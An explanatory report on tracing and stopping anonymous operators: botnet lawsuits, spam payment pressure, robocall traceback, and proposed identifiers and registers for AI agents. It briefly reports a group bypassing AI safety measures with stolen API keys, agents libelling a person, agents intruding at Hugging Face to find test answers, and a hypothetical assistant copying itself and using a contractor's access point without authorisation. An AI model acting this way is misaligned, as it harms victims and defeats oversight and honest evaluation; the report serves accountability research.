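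Other botnets replaced only part of Rustock's spam. Spam made up 83.1% of email in March and 72.9% in June, according to Computerwoche's *Rustock take-down proves botnets can be crippled, says Microsoft*. If the amount of legitimate email stayed the same, spam fell by about 45%, from 4.9 messages for every legitimate one to 2.7. Symantec found signs that a botnet called Grum had taken over some of Rustock's work, with changes only hours after the seizure.

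Rustock kept shrinking, from more than 1.6 million infected systems at the end of March to just over 700,000 in June by Microsoft's count, according to eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown*. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the operators' arrest and conviction, but the civil case ended without an operator in court, so Microsoft had nobody from whom to recover the money it had spent on finding them.

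### Two Glupteba defendants come to court

Google's *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2021) named two Russians, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov, along with 15 John Does. Google accused them of running Glupteba, a botnet of more than a million devices that stole login details and other account information. A federal court in New York granted a secret temporary order on 7 December 2021.

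When the two men didn't respond, the court clerk entered a default against them. They then hired a lawyer and asked Judge Denise Cote to cancel it. Google said it had sent them letters, emails and texts, and that Russian news outlets had covered the lawsuit. The men said they had heard of it only in January. Cote found it improbable that they had missed every message but cancelled the default in April 2022 because the question was still in dispute (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). Even a defendant with a known name and several known addresses can get a default cancelled by disputing that they knew about the lawsuit, and someone who claims that only their agent saw the notice would have a more plausible excuse.

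The two men appeared in court, but in November 2022 Cote gave a default judgment against them as a penalty for their conduct. She found in *Google LLC v. Starovikov* (2022) that they had failed to preserve critical evidence. She also concluded that they had come to court to "reap a profit from Google", as quoted in Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet*. They had offered Google the keys to Bitcoin accounts linked to the botnet in return for $1 million each.

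She also ordered the two men and their lawyer to pay Google's legal fees since 14 March 2022. Each is liable for the full amount, according to the court's summary of the ruling. The lawyer, who had an office in Brooklyn, was the only debtor with an obvious presence in New York. The order doesn't compensate the people whose devices and accounts Glupteba misused, and Google's announcement didn't mention any payment.

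The botnet also came back. The security company Nozomi Networks reported in December 2022 that a new Glupteba campaign had been running since June and used ten times as many hidden command servers as a campaign the year before. Google said the number of infected machines had fallen by 78%. Both findings can be true, because an operator can set up new servers before infecting as many machines again.

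Glupteba could recover because its operators had planned for a seizure. When an infected device lost contact with its server, it looked for a new address in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions copied across thousands of computers. A court can order a registry to redirect a domain, but there is no company it can order to delete a blockchain entry.

### BadBox 2.0 and defendants who won't pay

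Google's next large case, filed in May 2025, was against unnamed defendants listed as Does 1–25. It concerned BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than 10 million internet-connected televisions and other devices that criminals used for advertising fraud and other crimes. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) explains that many owners had bought devices with the malware already installed. These owners had even less chance of noticing it than the owner of an infected computer.

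The court granted a secret order on 30 May and a preliminary injunction on 1 July. TorrentFreak reported that Google blamed people in China but didn't know who they were. By then, the case had produced a court order to stop the botnet from operating, but no named defendants and no money. Google didn't publish a measurement of how much the order had reduced the fraud.

To get the preliminary injunction, Google had to show harm that money could not repair later. The judge held that it had, partly because the defendants probably wouldn't obey a judgment for damages (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2025). When an operator can't be made to pay, then, a claimant is unlikely to be compensated but has a stronger case for an order to stop. The same reasoning could help against an AI agent's operator, though the claimant would still need something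 for the order to act on.

### Storm-2139 and stolen access to AI models

Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 is the most similar to a case involving AI agents, because the defendants misused AI models that ran on Microsoft's servers. They used API keys stolen from Microsoft's customers, so the account records identified those customers instead of the defendants. People made these requests to get images, but an operator could also run an agent on a stolen key.

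Microsoft noticed the misuse in late July 2024. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group had made thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote its tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images.

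Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys before it went to court, and says that the misuse would otherwise have continued past September 2024. It still regarded the group as a threat because its members could start again with other stolen keys. Microsoft also found evidence that some members had targeted other AI vendors.

Microsoft sued ten John Does on 19 December 2024 (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). It chose the Virginia court that had handled the Waledac case, and argued that the defendants had used .org and .net domains that depended on registries in the state. The judge let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to its own server, known as a sinkhole, where investigators could study it. Microsoft also got early discovery and an order to preserve evidence at places that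 hosted the group's systems, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*.

After the case became public on 10 January 2025, members of the group began to blame each other. On a message board, one person posted what they said was another member's real name, which had leaked through accounts on coding sites. Others published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also emailed the lawyers, one of them on 11 January, offering information about their associates. A case against an operator who works alone would lack this source of information.

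On 27 February, ten weeks after filing suit, Microsoft named four defendants, whom it placed in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The amended complaint matches only the defendant in Iran to a numbered John Doe from the original complaint. It attributes that match to "investigation and discovery" but doesn't describe the evidence.

Microsoft had also identified two others, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the one in Illinois, while keeping the right to sue again, and said it was preparing referrals to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. It knew other defendants only by an online alias or a probable country.

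Few victims could have identified the defendants this way. Microsoft sold the access that the group stole, so it already held records that an outsider would have had to request. It also owns GitHub, where two of the four named defendants kept code. Even so, Microsoft took seven months after discovering the misuse to name them.

The amended complaint asks for damages and the defendants' profits. One claim allows $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing a technical protection, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts, for a total of $500,000 to $6.25 million. The people shown in the images are not claimants, so they would not automatically receive any of that money.

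By June 2026, Microsoft had reported no judgment, arrest or payment in the Storm-2139 case. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's timeline of its operations, mentions only the disruption for Storm-2139 but lists such results for other operations. Nigerian police made arrests linked to a password-stealing service, and an Egyptian court sentenced members of another group to two to three years in prison and fined them about $30,000. Prosecutors may still be working in secret on Storm-2139, but the public results so far are that four people were named and a website was seized.

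### How long takedowns last

| Case | Who was identified | What stopped, and for how long | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac | Nobody in the lawsuit; one man in a later prosecution | Commands to most infected computers, for at least six months | None reported |
| Rustock | No operator brought to court | The botnet's spam; total spam was still lower three months later | None reported |
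| Glupteba | Two people, named at the start | Part of the network; a new campaign began after about six months | Legal fees awarded, no payment reported |
| BadBox 2.0 | Nobody by July 2025 | An injunction against the operation, with no published measurement | None by July 2025 |
| Storm-2139 | Four people named, two more names withheld | Use of the known stolen keys, before the lawsuit; then a website | None reported by June 2026 |

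Most of these figures come from the companies that brought the cases or from their partners. Independent researchers have also studied takedowns, and found that the effects depend heavily on what the authorities seized. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a review of earlier botnet research, concludes that takedowns involving a seizure appear the most effective in the long term.

Seizing only a website's address often achieves much less. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 domains from "booters", services that flood a chosen website with traffic for a fee. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one service was back among the world's million most popular websites three days later. Its operator had registered a spare domain in June, and customers could log in with their old passwords. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) found that after two later waves of seizures, many services returned quickly, some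 within hours.

Claimants can take further action after the first seizure. In some cases, the court appoints a monitor who can approve action against new domains without a new lawsuit. A monitor oversaw one Microsoft case, against a Chinese espionage group, from the original order in December 2021 until June 2025. Continuing a takedown this way requires ongoing funding.

Microsoft made progress through a persistent campaign against illegal copies of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing program that criminals use to control hacked computers. After the first seizures in 2023, Microsoft sent hosting companies more than 238,000 notices. The average number of control servers fell by 68%, and their average lifespan fell from 49 days to 18, according to Microsoft (2025). But the number of servers began to rise again in March 2025, while the campaign was still running.

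A secret order can also harm people outside the case, since nobody is in court to object. In 2014, Microsoft obtained control of domains belonging to No-IP, a company that provides web addresses, because criminals were using some of them. The seizure disrupted service for many innocent customers, and Microsoft soon returned the domains. A mistaken order against a host or model vendor could similarly shut down agents unconnected to the harm.

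### Using the method against agents

The method suits break-ins and fraud better than defamation. The federal hacking law lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year, so a small business might qualify if an agent damaged its systems. Microsoft and Google could also use racketeering law, and Microsoft relied on its trademarks. Someone an agent has insulted usually has none of these claims. American courts are also very reluctant to ban speech before a trial. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a secret order against a political rally because officials had made no effort to notify the organisers.

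A claimant also needs something to seize. In situation (a), where a hidden operator uses a vendor's model, the vendor can close the account or cancel the key as soon as someone matches the harm to the account, which is hard for outsiders to do. Storm-2139 shows that cutting off access can work before any lawsuit. An operator who loses access can still try another vendor.

In situation (b), where the operator runs the model, a court could order a host to disconnect a rented machine. Some hosts deliberately serve criminals, and a court can act against those hosts too. In January 2026, Microsoft and its partners shut down RedVDS, which rented cheap, disposable virtual computers to fraudsters. If the agent runs on a computer at home, there may be no domain or rented server to seize, and the claimant would have to find the house before asking a court for the computer.

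A lawsuit could have the most lasting effect in situation (c), where the operator has abandoned the agent. Botnets return because somebody registers new domains and rents new servers. An abandoned agent has nobody to do that, so disconnecting its machine may be enough, unless the agent can obtain new accounts or machines by itself. Given the Hugging Face intrusion, seizing a fixed list of domains seems unlikely to always contain such an agent.

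An individual victim will rarely have the money or technical staff for a case like Microsoft's. A vendor or platform could sue instead, and unlike the victim, it could claim breach of contract, because the operator agreed to its terms of service. Microsoft included that claim in a 2026 suit against four John Does, two of whom had allegedly created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts, according to Internet Cases. But the vendor would be suing for its own losses. If the suit stopped the agent, it would protect future victims, but the person already harmed would still have nobody to collect from.

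## What worked against anonymous spammers and robocallers

Botnets such as Rustock sent spam because somebody profited from it. A seller of counterfeit pills can hide behind a botnet but still needs a bank to process customers' credit card payments, and a robocaller needs a phone company to carry the calls. Over more than twenty years, researchers and regulators have found that cutting off an anonymous operator's access to these companies can stop the operation. They have had far less success in making the operator pay.

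### Who counts as the sender under CAN-SPAM

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the US federal law on commercial email, applies to anyone who "initiates" a message. That includes anyone who "procures" it by intentionally paying or inducing another person to send it on their behalf. A pill seller who hires a spammer is therefore liable along with the spammer.

The act also bans false information in an email's header, which shows where the email came from. Even an accurate header breaks the rule if the sender got the address or domain name under false pretences. A business that benefits from other people's false headers also violates the act if it knew or should have known about the emails, expected to profit, and took no reasonable steps to prevent or report them.

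These rules would cover a company that paid someone to run a spamming agent. But most of the CAN-SPAM Act concerns commercial email, so an insulting blog post falls outside it. Ordinary recipients can't sue under it either, because Congress left enforcement to government agencies, states and internet access providers. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by a man who ran a small email service and made his living from spam lawsuits.

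An early report to Congress on the act's effectiveness by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, lists many lawsuits by the agency, internet providers and states. Collecting the money was harder. Facebook won $873 million by default in 2008 from Adam Guerbuez, a Canadian who had spammed its users, and $711 million the next year from Sanford Wallace. Both men went bankrupt, and Facebook said it didn't expect to receive most of the Wallace award. By contrast, the FTC's largest penalty under the act, $2.95 million in 2024, was against Verkada, a security-camera company that had never hidden its identity. Its marketing emails had no way to unsubscribe.

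### Why the FTC rejected a do-not-email register

The act also required the FTC to plan a national register of addresses that marketers must not email, like the do-not-call list opened in 2003. The FTC advised Congress against it, saying a register would fail to reduce spam, might increase it and could not be enforced effectively (FTC, 2004).

Email had no reliable way to check a sender's identity. A spammer could put any address in the "from" line, so the FTC would often not know whom to punish for ignoring a do-not-email register. Spammers could also use the register to find out which addresses were in use. *FTC Says No to DNE Registry (for now)* (Holland, 2004) quotes the agency's warning that it would be "largely powerless to identify those responsible" for such misuse. The FTC wanted a system for authenticating senders first, and thought better filtering and enforcement might then make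 a register unnecessary.

Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to prove that their messages come from the domain they display. This stops a spammer from impersonating a bank's domain, but it doesn't show who owns a domain. Someone who registers a new one under a false name can still pass every check. A public register of AI agents would have the same weakness if nobody verified who was registering.

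### Following spam to the bank

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues asked which of the services behind spam would be hardest for a spammer to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and focused on those advertising medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software.

The researchers followed each sale through its stages. Their software visited the advertised addresses and recorded any redirects and which companies had registered the domains and hosted the sites. The researchers then grouped sites that looked alike and linked most of them to 45 sales programs. These programs supply the shop, payment system and goods, and pay spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

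To see where the money went, the researchers attempted 120 purchases with specially issued Visa cards, and 56 of the payments went through completely. The card records identified the bank that had accepted each payment on the seller's behalf. A few banks handled payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and one bank in Azerbaijan processed more than 60% of the purchases.

Domains and web hosts were much easier to replace than merchant accounts, which let businesses accept card payments. A spammer could buy a new domain for a few dollars and use it the same day. A new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, cost more up front and required one of the few banks willing to take the risk.

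Suppose a seller takes in $1,000 a day and spends $400 a day on goods, staff and spammers. After every ten days of trading, somebody cuts off one service.

| Service cut off | Cost to replace | Days without sales | Income per day after replacement cost | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | $10 | 0 | $999 | $599 |
| Merchant account | $5,000 | 14 | $208 | –$192 |

Losing a domain barely affects the seller, but losing a merchant account makes the business unprofitable. The seller earns $10,000 in ten days, spends half of it on a new account and then waits two weeks. That leaves about $208 a day over the 24 days, which doesn't cover the running costs.

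Trademark owners soon tried this. They made test purchases, identified the sellers' banks and complained through the card networks, which can fine a bank for keeping an illegal seller as a customer. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked how sellers responded. Banks closed merchant accounts, and one participant on an underground forum complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Some programs, especially those selling pirated software, lost the ability to take cards.

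Some sellers adapted by moving among banks, turning away customers who looked like investigators, and demanding identity documents from buyers. These defences drove away genuine customers too. The campaign required continual test purchases and complaints, because a seller with a new bank account could start again. It worked best for brands whose owners were willing to pay for it.

The approach also had some success against booters, attack-for-hire services that often survived the seizure of their domains. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that a payment intervention could limit what these services did and make accepting payments riskier for them.

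### McColo

The sharpest single drop in spam came from disconnecting a hosting company, McColo of San Jose, California, whose servers controlled several of the world's largest spam botnets. On 11 November 2008, two network companies cut McColo's internet connections after a Washington Post reporter showed them evidence of this. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost at once.

Spam returned to about its old level within four months of the web host McColo's disconnection. McColo briefly got back online through another network company, which gave the Rustock botnet's operators time to direct their infected computers to new servers. The malware of another botnet, Srizbi, generated new domain names to try when it lost contact. Security researchers registered those names first for a while but stopped because of the cost, and the operators regained control.

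McColo had been a convenient host for spammers, but other hosts could do the same work. A single company can handle most of a harmful business and still be replaceable. Similarly, if one vendor accounted for a large share of known AI agent abuse, that would not show that banning the abusers would have a lasting effect, because they could switch to another vendor.

### Signatures on phone calls

Robocallers can hide who they are, as spammers could in 2004, because internet calling software lets them display almost any number as their caller ID. In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require phone companies to authenticate caller ID through a system called STIR/SHAKEN.

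When somebody makes a call, their phone company attaches a digital signature with one of three ratings. A full or "A-level" rating means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A partial rating means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed their right to use the number. The lowest rating is for calls that entered its network from elsewhere. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and uses the rating to decide whether to connect, label or block the call.

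The signature identifies the company that vouched for the call, not the caller. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) reports that only about 45% of call traffic has a full signature, partly because some smaller companies still use older equipment. The system also doesn't cover text messages. Unwanted automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, and some of that growth may come from spammers avoiding the new controls on calls.

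### Tracing a call hop by hop

A call often passes through several phone companies, and each one knows only which company handed it the call. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that the FCC designated under the TRACED Act, traces a call by asking the recipient's phone company which company handed it the call. It then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the caller's own phone company or a company fails to answer. The caller's company should then identify its customer.

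To trace a robocall, investigators used to need a separate subpoena for each phone company that had carried it. Since January 2024, the FCC has required every company to answer traceback requests within 24 hours. The Industry Traceback Group's *Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts of Suspected Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) gives the group's figures for 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
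| Traces of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Average hops in a robocall trace | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Companies that ignored at least three requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed traces in which the caller got a warning or lost service | 84% | 69% |

The group doesn't publish an average time per trace. If each company took the full 24 hours, a trace with 4.9 hops would take about five days. If each hop instead required a subpoena that took four to six weeks, as in the earlier estimate for a defamation claim, the same trace would take five to seven months.

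A few thousand traces can be useful because each represents a campaign that may involve millions of calls. The 69% figure is harder to interpret, since a warning may have little effect. In about 7% of completed traces, the caller's phone company said that someone had hacked its customer's system, so the customer on record was another victim.

Some traces end at a provider that doesn't respond. In May 2026, someone impersonated a company called Blue-Grace in calls to its employees. The group traced three of the calls, all to a provider called GUGUcompany, which didn't respond, according to the FCC.

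Ordinary victims can't order a trace. Requests come mainly from phone companies, call-analysis firms, government agencies and businesses whose names scammers are using, and businesses may have to pay for a trace. The group's director told the Senate that it was also working with banks to trace calls that display a bank's number and to find other potential victims (Bercu, 2025).

### The threat of disconnection

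Phone companies respond because the FCC can cut them off. Every company that carries calls must file its plan for preventing illegal robocalls in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. Other phone companies must not accept calls directly from a company that isn't listed, so removing a company from the database disconnects it from the American phone network.

Phone companies also have a duty to know their customers, which means taking "affirmative, effective measures" to stop them from making illegal calls. They must also know their upstream providers, the companies that hand them calls, and take reasonable steps to ensure that those companies aren't sending large amounts of illegal traffic. A phone company that ignores a robocaller is therefore at risk itself, even if the calls passed through several other companies first.

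The FCC rarely removed companies from its Robocall Mitigation Database until August 2025, when it removed 185 that had appeared in traces and, later that month, more than 1,200 others. But starting a new internet phone company is cheap. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that 30 or more new providers appeared in traces each month, and that some database filings used stolen company identities. In July 2026, the FCC proposed stricter filing rules to stop removed companies from re-entering the database, which held over 11,000 filings (FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026)).

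The share of robocall traces that end abroad fell from about half in 2020 to under 10% in 2025. The figure depends on where providers say they are, so the drop may only mean that foreign callers have moved behind American front companies. In November 2026, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from getting US phone numbers directly (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

Other callers now use SIM boxes, machines that hold many mobile SIM cards and make scam calls look like ordinary calls from mobile phones. Rupy (2026), in *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*, says that this costs more than internet calling and usually requires equipment in the United States, where police can find it. Forcing callers to switch to SIM boxes is therefore an achievement, even if the calls continue.

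The clearest success was against a campaign selling fake car warranties, which made more than 5 billion calls in three months of 2021. When the FCC ordered American phone companies to act against it, the calls fell by 80% within 24 hours, according to Rupy, a lawyer who helped develop the traceback group. Total robocalls have been harder to reduce. Americans received 4.2 billion in April 2026, about 13 each, though this includes legal calls such as appointment reminders. The Congressional Research Service notes that call volumes often rebound when callers find a way around a new control.

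### Fines that nobody collects

The FCC fined the people and companies behind the car-warranty robocall campaign nearly $300 million in 2023. When they didn't pay, the FCC referred the case to the Justice Department, because it can't sue to collect its own fines.

The FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025) lists ten such referrals from 2018 through 2024, with fines totaling roughly $900 million. Neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected anything under the main robocall statute in 2024. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal found that the FCC had collected $6,790 of the $208.4 million in robocall fines it had imposed since 2015.

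The Congressional Research Service found that the Justice Department had actively pursued two of nine cases referred between January 2018 and November 2023. The Service also says the department "recovered" a $9.9 million penalty from an Idaho man in 2024. The FCC reports no collections that year, so this was probably a court judgment he hadn't yet paid. In another 2024 case, a company agreed to a $10 million penalty for enabling billions of robocalls, but didn't have to pay because it couldn't afford to.

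The FCC now wants to put more of the responsibility on phone companies, which are easier to find than callers. In April 2026, it sought comment on making them collect a customer's name, physical address, government identification number and a second phone number before providing service. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) uses bank rules as a model. DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive KYC obligations for originating providers* (2026) says the proposed base penalty is $2,500 per call, so a careless company that let through 1,000 illegal calls could owe $2.5 million. At the time of the proposal, phone companies could still decide for themselves how to vet their customers.

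### The cloned Biden voice

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that seemed to come from President Biden. The voice used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and, according to prosecutors, suggested that people who voted in the primary couldn't vote in November. The caller ID showed the number of a prominent local political operative who had nothing to do with the calls. The person behind them had paid $150 for the recording, which was made with an AI voice-cloning tool.

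By 6 February, 16 days after the calls, investigators had traced them to Lingo Telecom, a phone company, and to its customer Life Corporation in Texas. Later that month, the public learned who had ordered the calls when a New Orleans magician told NBC News that he had made the recording for Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Kramer then admitted that he was behind the calls.

Lingo had signed the calls with an A-level rating, although its customer had no right to use the number. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024. It also agreed to check its customers' business records, addresses and phone numbers. The false signature made Lingo responsible for a specific statement it could have checked.

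The cases against Kramer himself had less effect. In September 2024, the FCC fined him $6 million for displaying a false number. He didn't pay, and the FCC referred the matter to the Justice Department in December. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, although he had admitted making the calls (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025).

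The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued Kramer, Lingo and Life Corporation. Life Corporation and a related company, Voice Broadcasting, agreed to a court judgment (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Consent Judgment*, 2025). Kramer never appeared, and in November 2025 the court ordered him by default to pay the three voters $22,500. He told reporters he would not pay that or the FCC fine (Insurance Journal, 2025).

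Kramer was an identified American who had confessed publicly, yet the voters had still received nothing from him when he made that statement. The phone company paid the $1 million, and civil penalties go to the government, not to the people who received the calls.

### What an agent's operator can't easily replace

These campaigns suggest looking for a service that the operator needs, that few companies provide, and that is slow and expensive to replace. For AI agents, which service fits that description depends on the harm.

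| What the operator needs | How easy it is to replace | Harms that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model | Fairly easy: several vendors, resellers and open-weight models | Nearly all |
| A computer or server | Easy: many hosts, or a machine at home | All |
| Email addresses and domains | Very easy: minutes, and little or no money | Most |
| A phone connection | Harder: phone companies risk disconnection | Phone scams |
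| A way to take card payments | Hard: days or weeks, and a willing bank | Fake shops and subscriptions |
| Cryptocurrency | Easy to receive, harder to turn into cash unnoticed | Extortion, investment scams |
| An audience | An account is easy to replace, but its followers and reputation are not | Defamation, harassment |

Model vendors resemble the banks in *Click Trajectories* in that a few companies sell access to the best models, but an operator can replace a vendor more easily than a spammer could replace a bank. An operator banned by one vendor can try another, buy through a reseller or run an open-weight model on rented machines. Bans would be harder to get around if vendors verified their customers' identities, but only the strongest closed models would be hard to replace, and many harmful tasks don't need them.

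Spammers needed a bank's approval to take card payments from thousands of strangers, and few banks would give it. An agent's operator may only need to make payments, for a model and a server, and can do so with an ordinary, prepaid or stolen card. Payment pressure is therefore most promising against operators who sell something or collect money from victims. A scammer can ask for cryptocurrency or gift cards instead, but some victims will find this too difficult or suspicious.

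Traceback is also hard to copy for AI agents. Phone companies keep records of the calls they exchange, one regulator can demand answers from all of them, and a company that refuses can lose its connection to the phone network. An agent's activity may pass through a platform, a VPN, a host and a model vendor in different countries, and no regulator can require all of them to answer within 24 hours.

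An abandoned agent that depends on paid services will usually stop once its operator's card expires, though this could take years.

The method doesn't suit defamation, which often brings in no income to cut off. The operator of MJ Rathbun described a social experiment, and nothing suggests that the article about Scott Shambaugh earned any money. Losing a bank turned the pill seller's profit into a loss, but a person who publishes insults for amusement or revenge already accepts a small loss, and the price of a new domain won't put them off. The same applies to sabotage, and to intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents were looking for test answers.

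Platforms can still reduce the article's audience by removing it from a popular site or from search results, and an operator who opens a new account has to build an audience again. But American law generally lets platforms decide whether to remove it, and another copy can appear elsewhere. Removal also doesn't compensate anyone for the damage already done.

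## Agent identifiers and public registers

An agent identifier is a label or credential that an agent presents and somebody can trace to a responsible person, as the police can trace a car's number plate. If every agent carried one, a victim wouldn't have to search a vendor's logs or follow network addresses from company to company. No country is known to require identifiers for agents in general, but engineers have built most of the technology needed, and several governments have drafted plans.

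### How an identifier leads to a person

Suppose a code-sharing site lets agents post only if they have an identifier. The process would have five steps:

1. **Verification.** An issuer, such as a bank, a government office or a model vendor, checks the operator's passport and records their name and address.
2. **Credential.** The operator's software creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The issuer signs a certificate stating that it has verified the person behind the public key. The certificate has a serial number but doesn't need to include a name.
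3. **Signing.** Whenever the agent contacts the site, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from the request. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it.
4. **Checking.** The site checks the signature and the certificate, makes sure that the issuer hasn't cancelled the certificate, and accepts the request. It keeps a copy of the signature.
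5. **Disclosure.** If the agent libels someone, the victim gets the serial number from the site, and a court orders the issuer to name the person behind it.

In the earlier estimate for a defamation claim, tracing the operator through network providers and a model vendor took 12 weeks and required 18 hours of a lawyer's time. A single subpoena to the identifier's issuer would replace both steps. If that took four weeks and required six hours of a lawyer's time, the whole search would take 18 weeks instead of 26 and cost $19,200 instead of $24,000. The better odds of finding the operator matter more than the savings, since a VPN or a throwaway email address would no longer hide them.

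An agent's signature authenticates only the data it covers. An agent might sign just the site's address and the time, which shows only that it visited. It could also sign a digest of its post. A digest is a short code that changes if anyone alters a word of the post, and a victim needs the agent's signature on it to show a court that the agent sent those exact words. The site and the issuer must also keep their records until the victim's deadline to sue has passed.

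### Public names and sealed identities

A register could publish every operator's name. Victims could then sue without first asking a court for an unmasking order, but anyone with a grudge against an agent could also look up its operator, even if the agent had only annoyed them.

The alternative is a sealed identity, which only the issuer knows and must keep secret unless the law requires disclosure. *How to Count AIs* compares this to a credit card payment, in which the shop learns that the card is valid but only the bank knows whose it is. A judge can then apply the usual tests for unmasking anonymous speakers before the issuer discloses the name, though the victim still has to pay for that procedure.

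If an agent uses a plain serial number, two sites that compare records can see that the same agent visited both. Group signatures, which the cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst described in 1991, avoid this weakness. Each member of a group signs with their own key. Anyone can check that some member signed, but only a designated "opener" can find out which one. In later versions, designers can split the opener's power between two bodies, such as the issuer and a court, so that neither can identify a signer alone.

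### Signed requests and delegated authority

The 2024 paper *IDs for AI Systems* proposed giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each aircraft has its own registration. Other parties could use the identifier to look up information such as the system's safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. According to the paper, identifiers would be most useful for systems that make payments or contact people.

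*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents carry proof of their operator's permission. The design extends OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on someone's account without knowing the password. The agent carries three tokens, which identify the user, identify the agent, and list what the user has authorised the agent to do. Before accepting a $100 order, a shop could check that the agent has permission to spend that much. In a dispute, the same tokens would show whether the operator had authorised the purchase.

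Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, has promoted a simpler scheme called Web Bot Auth since 2025. A bot's owner publishes a public key on a website, and the bot signs its requests with the matching private key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does this. Its signature shows a site that the visitor is OpenAI's agent but not which customer sent it, so a victim would still need OpenAI's records. A hidden operator could also publish a key on a domain registered under a false name, as a spammer can pass email authentication with a new domain.

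The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is still working out what an agent identifier should identify. At its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, two working groups held a joint session on identifying software, and another session covered tracing what agents do on other people's behalf. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that existing standards have been imprecise about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy. The distinction matters for liability because thousands of operators may run the same software.

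The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approached the problem from the point of view of companies that use agents. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks how existing standards such as OAuth could help an organisation identify its agents, limit their permissions and link their actions to people. This would help a company find out which employee's agent deleted a database, but it wouldn't help someone attacked by an outside agent find its operator.

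### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* proposes the most ambitious register, based on a distinction between thin and thick identity. Thin identity connects an AI's action to a human being, a link that a victim needs in order to sue. Thick identity divides AI systems into separate agents with stable goals, so that the law can give the agents themselves a reason to behave well.

In the article's hypothetical case of network crimes, an AI assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models to speed up a user's internet connection. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the use of a defence contractor's access point.

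The proposed solution is an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that AI systems run and humans own. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its founders must disclose who owns it, and a change of owner takes effect only after being publicly recorded.

A national register would list each A-corp's owners and public keys. The AI that manages the A-corp would hold a master key and issue tokens with limited powers to other agents. For example, one token might only let an agent inspect network settings, and another might let it spend up to $100. Whatever an agent did with a valid token would legally be the A-corp's act, so the A-corp couldn't argue that a subordinate agent had exceeded its job. Investigators could trace the tokens back to the master key and then to the owner.

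Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's need for money. Agents need computing power to pursue any goal, and an A-corp that pays damages has less to spend on it. The agents in charge therefore have a reason to avoid causing harm and to share control only with agents whose goals match their own. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money. This argument comes from economic theory and depends on agents responding predictably to such incentives.

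A victim can benefit from the A-corp even if that theory is wrong. In situation (c), where the operator has abandoned the agent, a court could seize the A-corp's assets, which would compensate the victim and cut off the money that keeps the agent running. But this works only if the operator registered the agent before abandoning it.

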